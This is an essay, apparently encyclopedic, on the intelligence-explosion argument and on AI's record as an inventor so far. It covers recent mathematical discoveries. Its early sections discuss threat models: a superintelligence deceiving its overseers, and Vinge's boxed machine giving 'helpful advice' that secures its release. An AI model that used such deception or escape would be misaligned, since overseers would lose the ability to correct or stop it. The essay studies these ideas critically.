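# Whether advanced AI could out-invent and out-manoeuvre its human overseers

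## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine designs a better one, and so on until the resulting systems far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Most writers now call such a system a superintelligence, though the statistician I. J. Good, who gave the explosion its name, called it an ultraintelligent machine. The idea usually comes with a warning that such a system might also outwit the people supposed to supervise it.

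The argument makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that machines could out-invent people, meaning they could produce new and useful ideas, methods or devices faster or better than people can, even people working together. The second is that machines could out-manoeuvre their overseers, the people or institutions with the task and the authority to check, correct or stop an AI system. That means using planning, persuasion or deception to get their way when their overseers would object if they understood. It is easy to move from the first claim to the second without noticing.

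### The argument in five steps

Different authors put the argument differently. Laid out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Invention is intellectual work.
2. Machines can come to do intellectual work better than people do.
3. Designing AI is intellectual work too, so machines that do it well can help to make better machines, and progress may feed on itself.
4. The systems that come out of this process could far exceed people.
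5. Superior ability includes superior planning, persuasion and deception, so overseers could lose control.

The loop in step 3 is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more.

Someone can accept the first four steps and still reject the fifth. A machine that out-invents every laboratory on Earth might still be poor at reading people, much as a brilliant chemist may be easy to fool. Its overseers might also keep control of things that cleverness does not replace, such as the electricity supply, the money and the legal right to switch the machine off.

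The fifth step also needs a premise missing from the list, that the system's aims conflict with those of its overseers. An aim in this sense need not involve feelings. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. The argument requires only behaviour of this kind, which steers towards some outcome and corrects course when something gets in the way. A superintelligence that steered towards what its overseers wanted would have little reason to deceive them, however good it was at deception. But a system can mislead its overseers without being superintelligent, just as human fraudsters mislead other people.

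### From Turing to Chalmers

The worry that machines would take control is older than the argument that they could design better machines. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a newspaper letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines", as Taylor and Dorin recount. The mathematician Alan Turing had Butler in mind when he gave a talk on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *Irony with a Point*, a modern study of Turing's comments, stresses that his focus was on intellectuals who would be afraid of losing their jobs. Turing was making a remark more than an argument, as he did not mention machines designing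 better machines or explain how they would take control.

Good, who had worked alongside Turing, supplied the mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. The argument's premise about aims therefore dates back to at least 1959. Good also expected the change to be abrupt, because he doubted that any mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a critical size. That doubt has proved mistaken, since many AI systems have been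 useful without setting off an explosion.

In his 1962 essay, Good described in more detail how machine intelligence might grow. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, leaving us with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", but thought it probably wouldn't. In a note at the end of the essay, an editor suggested that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time over them.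 Later critics of the intelligence explosion have developed a similar argument about bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that limit a whole process however abundant everything else becomes.

In a widely quoted passage from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good argued that this would lead to an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

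People who quote the passage often drop that last clause, as Gizmodo complained in an article about Good. Good left it out himself when he repeated the claim in his conclusions. The clause matters because it makes the favourable outcome conditional on control. It is also an odd safeguard, because the overseers would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and would have to trust its answer before they had any independent way to check it.

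Good nevertheless opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He proposed valuing one at a "megakeynes", a million times the estimated worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but admitted that the value might be negative. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast and the 1978 one were wrong, which suggests that Good underestimated how hard it would be to match human intelligence. Their failure is weaker evidence against the reasoning about what would happen afterwards.

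Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the common assumption that a machine must remain under human control because people made it. He pointed to checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the person who had programmed them.

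Wiener's main fear was that a machine might work so fast that it finished its task before anyone understood its method, when criticism would come too late to help. In one of his examples, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner gives the factory the wrong purpose and finds out too late, but nothing in the factory is superintelligent or deceives anyone. The example supports the fear of losing control but not the idea of an intelligence explosion, and it shows that people can lose control without being out-manoeuvred.

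Wiener came closer to the fifth step when he compared machines to slaves. He observed that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, whereas a machine's aims depend on how people build it.

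In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge linked runaway growth in machine intelligence to the loss of human control. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's paragraph, including its proviso, but thought Good had not followed the argument through. He wrote that the kind of machine Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

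Vinge also doubted that anyone could keep such a machine locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home by masters who think a million times more slowly, with only a narrow channel for messages between them. Ten years of the prisoner's planning would take about five minutes of the masters' time, and the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to their release. The example assumes that the machine wants to escape, as a prisoner would. Vinge came closest to defending that assumption when he argued that competition would favour unrestricted machines, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able. He did allow that none of this might happen, for instance because designing ever more complex hardware might resist automation.

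The philosopher David Chalmers gave the most careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way, there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He based the first premise partly on the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without forethought. For the second, he argued that almost any method of building AI, other than copying a brain, could be improved.

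The argument depends most on its last premise, which rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis. This thesis holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations yield a hundredfold gain. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers took diminishing returns seriously, but he replied that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. His example was Turing, who produced the computer, and an average person, who produced nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, though one pair of people is weak evidence for a general law.

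An explosion in one capacity, such as programming, brings explosions in others only if they rise along with it, and Chalmers considered it an open question how far they would. The fifth step needs such a link between skill at designing AI and skill at handling people. Chalmers also asked whether intelligence determines what a system values. On David Hume's view it does not, so a machine of any intelligence could have any aims. On Immanuel Kant's view a fully rational being would also be moral, so a superintelligence might be benign. Chalmers leaned towards Hume. If Hume is right, greater intelligence neither protects against conflicting aims nor gives any reason to expect them.

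Chalmers ends his quotation from Good just before the proviso about docility, but a good part of his own paper deals with the problem it raises. He considered keeping AI inside a simulated world and concluded that a perfect seal would be pointless, because observing the system at all lets information out. He wrote of a superintelligence in such a world that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will", but left open whether it would want to. Nick Bostrom, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, have argued at length that this danger is real. Brundage (2015) found Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* clearer and more rigorous than the literature before it.

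### AI systems and their overseers in 2026

Turing, Good, Wiener, Vinge and Chalmers all wrote before today's AI models existed. A present-day model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, and often images or sound, and computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is. Repeating that step many times produces an essay, a proof or a computer program. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program, rather than a person, sets them by repeatedly making small changes that improve the model's predictions on an enormous quantity of text.

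Further training then shapes how the model responds. People or other models rate sample answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. For mathematics and computer code, a program can often check the answer, and training then reinforces the kind of text that led to a correct one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent progress in those two fields. Developers know the training procedure in detail but understand the workings of the finished model much less well, which is the position Wiener described with checkers.

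An AI agent is a model combined with software that carries out the commands the model writes, such as searching the web or running code. The software adds each result to the text the model is working from, and the cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or someone stops it. A developer can run many copies of one model at once as a team of agents.

The nearest overseers are the developer's own staff, who test a model before release, decide what it may do, monitor its use and can withdraw it. Outside evaluators also run tests, but they usually depend on the developer for access. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Salvaggio, Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Governments can pass laws,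 demand information or restrict a release, but they rely heavily on what developers and evaluators tell them.

Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company was merging into its software. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) in one year as they would earlier have done in two, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with programming. Agents have had more trouble with research as a whole. Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the human researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and at giving up on approaches that had plainly failed.

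People interpret such evidence very differently. Those who expect a runaway agree with Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, who argue in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that machines able to make themselves smarter would keep finding further improvements and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Others expect AI to speed up research a great deal until something like scarce computing power or slow experiments holds it back. A third group sees AI as an ordinary technology, like electricity, that will spread over decades while people and institutions adapt and stay in charge. Still others doubt that intelligence scales in the way the argument needs. Salvaggio, for example, argues that getting better at tasks with checkable answers does not imply getting better at the other things a machine would need to improve itself.

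## Is a machine that invents different in kind from earlier tools?

People who expect AI to cause runaway progress and people who see it as an ordinary technology disagree partly about history. Earlier tools also helped people invent, sometimes enormously, but none led to runaway progress. Anyone who expects AI to do so needs to explain what makes it different.

### The case for a difference in kind

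Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies. In a TED talk that he published as *The Narrow Path* (2025), he said that advances in biotechnology and rocketry do not advance each other, but better general intelligence could "accelerate progress in every field of science and technology simultaneously". He explained in a later interview, published in The Singju Post as *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), that all science and technology comes from human thinking, so automating thought would speed up all of it. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he contrasted AI with the tractor, which took over only the muscle work on farms.

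The comparison with rockets makes the argument that AI is different in kind look slightly stronger than it is. AI is surely broader than a rocket, though even rockets have helped other fields by launching satellites for astronomers and weather forecasters. Electricity and computers are a harder comparison because they have helped nearly every science.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari puts more weight on what a machine does than on how widely people can use it, and he concludes that AI is an agent, not a tool. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he points out that Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, whereas AI can. At Davos in January 2026, according to a transcript on TubeScript, he called AI "a knife that can invent new kinds of knives". In a passage that Currier reposted on a blog, Harari adds that AIs can create better AIs, while nuclear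 bombs cannot invent more powerful bombs.

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) rejects that conclusion. She argues that machines are not agents because they cannot act with forethought and intention or reflect on their own conduct, and that talk of machine agency hides the people who design and control them. This is a serious point about responsibility, but it matters less for the claim about invention, because a program that designs a useful new drug has done so whether or not it counts as an agent.

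Holden Karnofsky gave the claim its most precise form in 2021, when he described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. PASTA means AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a collection of them, and it would not need every human ability or have to be cleverer than people. If such systems were merely as good as people at finding ways to make more of themselves, new ideas would lead to more systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky explained that the computers of the time did not start this loop because they could do only some of the work, and people had to do the rest, but the human population grows slowly.

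The word "all" matters most here, because if a tool does nine-tenths of the work of invention, people still set the pace of the last tenth.

### Earlier tools that changed how people invent

Economists call a broad technology of this sort a general-purpose technology. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) gives the usual three conditions: many sectors use it, it prompts further invention in those sectors, and it keeps improving rapidly. The electric motor is a classic case, since it changed factories, farms, shops and house-building.

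In work that Cockburn and colleagues draw on, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg showed in 1995 how advances in such a technology and inventions by its users encourage each other. A better microprocessor makes it worthwhile to invent new software and machines, which create demand for a still better microprocessor. Both sides can have too little reason to invest, because a chip-maker cannot collect most of the gains that its chips bring to other industries, and its customers face the same problem in reverse. Even so, a technology can contribute to its own improvement for decades without being intelligent.

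Zvi Griliches identified another kind of breakthrough in his 1957 study of hybrid corn. In *Zvi Griliches's Contributions to the Economics of Technology and Growth*, Diamond ranks the study as his most important contribution. Breeders had previously concentrated on self-fertilised varieties. In double-cross hybridisation, a breeder first fertilises plants with their own pollen for several generations, which produces uniform but rather weak lines. The breeder then crosses line A with line B and line C with line D, and crosses the two resulting hybrids with each other. The seed from this final cross grows into unusually vigorous plants.

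The method for breeding hybrid corn mattered more than any one variety it produced. Breeders in Iowa and Alabama could start from different lines and each produce a variety suited to the local soil and weather. Griliches therefore called the discovery "the invention of a method of inventing". But the method was no help in designing bridges, and it still needed a breeder to choose the lines, grow the plants and decide which to keep.

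A technology can be general-purpose, a method of invention, both, or neither. Cockburn and colleagues classify ordinary industrial robots as neither. Self-driving vehicles may find very wide uses, but they do not change how people invent. The software that interprets brain scans transformed the study of the brain but has little application outside it. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks that underlies today's AI models, could be both. Cockburn and colleagues count only a handful of earlier inventions that were both, including the optical lens. People bought lenses for spectacles, but lenses had their greatest effect through the microscope and the telescope, which opened up whole fields of research.

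On this view, AI belongs to a rare class but isn't its first member. Cockburn and colleagues admitted that their classification was largely speculative. Their leading example was Atomwise, a company whose network predicts which molecules might work as drugs. When they wrote, no drug from such methods had reached the market.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, judge that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, is probably both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. In a representative US Census Bureau survey, about 17 per cent of firms were using it in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88 per cent the previous November from a sample with many large corporations. In research, AI can repair imperfect telescope images,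 help to analyse text and draft grant applications. Baily and colleagues also found that the number of public companies mentioning AI in connection with research rose suddenly, to about 60 a quarter in 2023.

The evidence on research is weaker than the evidence on use. A company can mention AI and research together while doing very little with either. Baily and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and warn that the benefits may take a long time to arrive. Engineers had the transistor and the basics of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge that economists credit to information technology came about fifty years later.

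### What the machine does that a microscope does not

Inventing something involves choosing a problem, proposing solutions, testing them and judging the results. A microscope lets a biologist see a cell, and the biologist does everything else. Double-cross hybridisation goes a little further, because the method itself produces new varieties, though only from lines the breeder has picked. Atomwise's neural network does part of the judging by estimating which molecules are promising before anyone runs an experiment.

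Current models take on more of the sequence. They propose proofs, programs and designs in many fields. When a computer can run the test, they can also carry it out, read the result and try again. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. No earlier tool worked this way across so many subjects, which is the best evidence that Harari has noticed a real difference, whether or not "agent" is the right word for it.

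AI systems are weaker at choosing problems. People still usually decide what a system should work on, and the agents in the study that Salvaggio described were poor at choosing hypotheses. Judgement includes both checking whether a proof is valid and deciding whether the theorem was worth proving. A program can do the first, but the second requires some idea of what matters, which no checker provides.

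Baily and colleagues also question whether generative models capture the underlying structure of what they describe or only a large collection of rules of thumb. They argue that nobody can state a fundamental law without a model of that structure. Lacking such a model might limit what AI can do for basic science, but it seems less of a problem for invention. Farmers have grown hybrid corn for generations, even though geneticists still argue about why hybrid plants are so vigorous.

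### More combinations than anyone can test

A machine that proposes solutions is most useful when people are short of proposals. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that people are not short of them in the long run. He modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a research station crosses existing plants to get new varieties. A stock of n ideas contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas give 4,950 pairs and 200 give 19,900. Including groups of three adds 161,700 combinations for 100 ideas.

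Suppose one in every hundred pairs of ideas yields a useful new idea, and people can test every pair as soon as it becomes available. Starting from 100 ideas, they would gain about 50 new ones in the first year, 62 in the second, 112 in the third and 300 in the fourth. Growth accelerates because people can combine each new idea with all the others.

If laboratories can test only 1,000 pairs a year, they gain only 10 ideas a year. After ten years they have 200 ideas and 9,900 untested pairs, twice the backlog they started with, and annual growth in their stock of ideas has fallen from 10 per cent to 5. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in finding potential ideas than in turning them into something usable.

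In this model, a machine that only suggested more pairs would lengthen the queue. A machine that predicted which pairs were worth testing would help far more, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl give AI this role in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*. If good predictions raised the success rate from one test in 100 to one in 25, the same laboratories would gain 40 ideas a year, four times as many as before. Because that number is fixed, annual growth would fall from 40 per cent at the start to 8 per cent after ten years. For growth to keep speeding up, testing capacity has to grow too, or the predictions have to keep improving.

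Testing can grow much more in some fields than in others. In mathematics and software, more computing power means more tests. In medicine, a test may mean giving a drug to several thousand people and waiting for the results. People may also need to check the output before they rely on it. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with the MIT researcher Christian Catalini, is about the limits of human verification as AI takes over more work.

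Inventing may also become harder as the easier inventions run out. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* starts from a deliberately simple model in which everyone is an inventor and each step of technological progress takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. The population doubles every century, so civilisation climbs one step per century. On these assumptions, a tool that permanently doubled everyone's inventive output would shorten the next step to about 58 years. The two steps after that would take about 74 and 85 years, and the pace would gradually return towards one step per century.

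So even a very good tool can make progress come sooner without changing its long-run rate. Karnofsky's loop would change the rate, because the supply of inventors would grow along with the supply of ideas. That is closer to a difference in kind than breadth is.

### Feedback without a runaway

The software engineer Ramez Naam objected in 2010 that machines have long helped to improve machines. His example, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*, was the chip-maker Intel. Its engineers design chips with the help of computers, the new chips make computers faster, and faster computers help with the next design. Yet Intel's growth had slowed, as growth does at most large technology companies.

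Improvement in the chips themselves is a better measure of this feedback than a company's growth, which can slow because the company runs out of customers. According to figures from Baily and colleagues, a $349 graphics processor in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, and a $299 one in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion. Computing power therefore became almost 60 times cheaper, but this took 17 years and the efforts of a huge industry.

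Karnofsky would answer that faster computers did not give Intel more engineers. Vinding doubts that engineers are the main constraint. He argues that even with a million times as many agents writing better software, chip production and energy would soon limit progress, which would again depend on growth in the whole economy. Intel's history can't settle this disagreement, because nobody has yet run the loop with abundant engineers and everything else scarce.

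### The weakest link

Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute criticized Good's phrase about the last invention in *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, published by Project Syndicate in March 2026. Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold, and its superb engines could not make up for that. Similarly, an AI might find a brilliant drug that never helps anyone because it fails at clinical trials, manufacturing or regulatory approval.

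If a hypothetical drug takes three years to discover and seven to test and approve, an AI that makes discovery 100 times faster reduces the total only from ten years to a little over seven.

This is a good reply to Harris, who treats thinking as if it were all that progress requires. A guest on the podcast of his own organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, raised a similar doubt, telling him that building superintelligence was not the best way to start saving lives today. But the links in the chain also affect one another. If AI chose drug candidates well enough to raise the share that pass their trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs. A machine that could do any intellectual task might also design better trials or plan the factory, but it couldn't make a patient's body respond any sooner.

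Several of Frey's weak links are also deliberate safeguards. Someone trying to build a weapon, or a machine with the same aim, would not wait for regulatory approval, although either would still need materials and somewhere to work. The objection is therefore stronger against promises of rapid benefit than against fears of misuse.

Frey adds that much know-how is never written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because they couldn't learn from blueprints how the work fitted together. Putting sensors everywhere might capture some of this knowledge, but workers may not cooperate and European privacy law is an obstacle. The point is sound, but since the delegations thought the trip worth making, it shows that such knowledge spreads slowly, not that it can't spread.

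Frey's remaining argument is that AI would have to outperform people who are using AI, not just people working alone. In 2023, researchers showed that a human amateur could beat top programs at the board game Go by steering them into unusual positions. Machines far above human level can evidently have serious weaknesses. Human insight deserves less credit for this win than it might seem, since the researchers found the weakness by training another program to look for it. The result still supports Frey's argument, because a person helped by a machine beat a stronger player.

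### Intellect and accumulated technique

No single genius had all the know-how in Ford's factories, and this leads to a more general objection. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. Human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, but techne has improved considerably. A machine could therefore be more intelligent than any person and still be less capable than people with all their equipment and methods.

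Jebari and Lundborg also argue that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does. A machine gaining in techne would overtake the people with the least of it long before it overtook those with the most. They therefore expect a prolonged transition rather than an explosion, and think that human organisations could control AI.

In *The Intelligence Explosion*, Meyer reports a related argument by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas that every earlier leap in intelligence was social. A Sumerian grain accountant did not understand macroeconomics, but he worked in a system that achieved more than he could have alone. In their view, AI continues this history.

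These arguments seriously weaken the idea that a solitary machine could think its way to supremacy from nothing. They apply less strongly to the machines that people are actually building. A model trained on an enormous quantity of human writing starts with much of the techne that people have written down, and developers can give thousands of copies the same software tools that people use. Intellect also affects how much technique anyone can absorb; a chimpanzee, for example, would learn very little from a library. We can judge from the wide spread of human techne how much a machine has to acquire, but not how quickly it will acquire it.

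### Kind or degree?

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes like this depend more on beliefs about how technology develops over the long run than on technical facts about AI. A rising curve is not enough to establish a break with the past. As a caution, the paper cites the historian Henry Adams, who in the early twentieth century extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

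So far, AI differs from earlier tools in degree. Computers and lenses were also broad technologies that changed how people invent, and both left people in charge. The difference is large because no earlier tool has proposed solutions in so many fields or tested so many of those solutions itself.

A machine that invents would be different in kind from earlier tools if it could also choose worthwhile problems, judge which results mattered and get the necessary testing done without waiting for people. The number of inventors would then no longer depend on the number of humans, and history would be a much poorer guide. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk, is a prominent defence of the view that AI is a normal technology, but it calls that framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Machines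 could reach this level of independence in mathematics and software well before medicine, because a computer can check a proof in seconds, while a clinical trial takes years.

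## What have AI systems invented so far?

In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. His remark already sounded dated when METR (2026) recalled it sixteen months later in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* By December 2026 AI systems had disproved two famous mathematical conjectures and proved an even more famous one, the Riemann hypothesis. They had also found flaws in widely used software and designed working viruses. Whether this amounts to out-inventing people depends on how new the ideas were and how much of the work people still did.

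In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity, which offer a way to judge newness. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity stays within an accepted way of thinking and finds something nobody had noticed, as when a chess player discovers a strong new opening. Transformational creativity changes the way of thinking itself, so that people can have ideas that made no sense before. Mathematicians did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and got new geometries. One result can involve more than one kind, and experts often disagree about which ones.

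Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everybody. An invention has to be new to everybody, which rules out some impressive work. For example, Andrew Wiles had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s when Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof of it that a computer can check line by line, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years.

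### AlphaEvolve and the search for better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve explores in Boden's sense, because people mark out a space of possible programs and the system searches it. Novikov and colleagues (2025) described the procedure in *AlphaEvolve*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person writes a program that does the job, however badly, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes an evaluator, a second program that runs any candidate and gives it a score.
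2. AlphaEvolve picks one of the programs it has stored so far, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them all in a prompt.
3. A language model, in this case Google's Gemini, proposes changes to the chosen program.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. Cheap tests can come first, so that hopeless candidates don't waste computing time.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising programs, including some that are merely unusual, and returns to step 2.

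This is a bit like breeding corn, with the evaluator selecting which programs to keep. Older evolutionary methods mostly changed programs at random, whereas a language model's changes have some chance of making sense, so fewer candidates are useless.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also sped up a piece of the code that Google uses to train Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve runs on, by 23 per cent. This cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that the code took up about a twentieth of that time.

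Mathematicians then tried the system on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, thought an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months. But no single expert could have covered all the fields involved.

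### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if it is scaled correctly. In a large grid of whole-number points, a point far from the edge has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², and 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into one unit. Erdős got slightly more than n pairs by choosing distances whose squares are sums of two squares in more and more ways. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that if the number of pairs is n^(1+a), then a has to shrink towards zero as n grows.

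In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. It constructed arrangements in which the value of *a* stays above a fixed positive number however large *n* gets. Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and added their own comments (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*). The fixed number is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in their version, but any positive number is enough to disprove the conjecture.

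The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Mathematicians know many larger systems of this kind, called number fields. The natural way to generalise Erdős's method is to choose one field and take more and more points from it. Will Sawin, one of the nine, explained that this is discouraging because every field leads back to Erdős's old result, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let the degree of the field, which is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its numbers, grow without limit.

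That works because, in a suitable sequence of fields, certain prime numbers split into more and more factors, and each factor multiplies the number of possible choices. Suppose an arrangement has at most Aᶠ points and at least Bᶠ pairs at unit distance, where f grows with the degree of the field and B is larger than A. The number of pairs is then at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, which is always above 1. If A = 100 and B = 110, for example, the power is about 1.02. The points start out in a space of many dimensions, but projecting them onto a plane keeps the chosen distances at exactly one.

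Number theorists had been building such sequences of fields since the 1960s, and Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". But Arul Shankar thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample himself and had thought of letting the degree grow, but he was intimidated because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail.

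Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try fields of increasing degree. He guessed that the full set would be fairly short, and shorter than the set needed for the best human work on a related Erdős problem. He would still have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation.

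Melanie Matchett Wood believed that suitable experts would have found the counterexample if they had been asked to look for one. Nobody had a reason to ask, because most people thought Erdős was right. Most of the model's reasoning went into trying to prove him wrong. This suggests that the model combined existing ideas, with some daring exploration, rather than transforming geometry. But if humans could have solved the problem and didn't, a machine that keeps trying unfashionable ideas adds something that human mathematics lacked.

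### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a post on X (Monash Lens). The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. If such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, one can undo it near any given point. According to the conjecture, one can then undo the whole map too. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample independently in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

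The map passes the local test, but it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the starting point can't be recovered from the result. Anyone can check this by hand, but finding the map was harder. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, counted 1,299 equations that have to hold at once, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concluded that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map.

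Mathematicians worked out afterwards why the map exists. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) arises in three ways, since any of its three factors could have been the linear one, so you can't identify the original pair from the cubic alone. But someone who already knows roughly what the pair was can recover it exactly, provided that the two expressions have no root in common and a rule fixes their scale. Under these conditions, multiplication can be reversed near any such pair but not overall, which is the property a counterexample must have.

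The remaining task is to turn this into a map on ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao gave a calculation that does so, but said he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

On Boden's scale this looks like exploration, since polynomials are familiar and anyone could have found the map. Exploration can still be very hard, and here the machine produced the map before people had the theory that explains it.

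### From single problems to thousands

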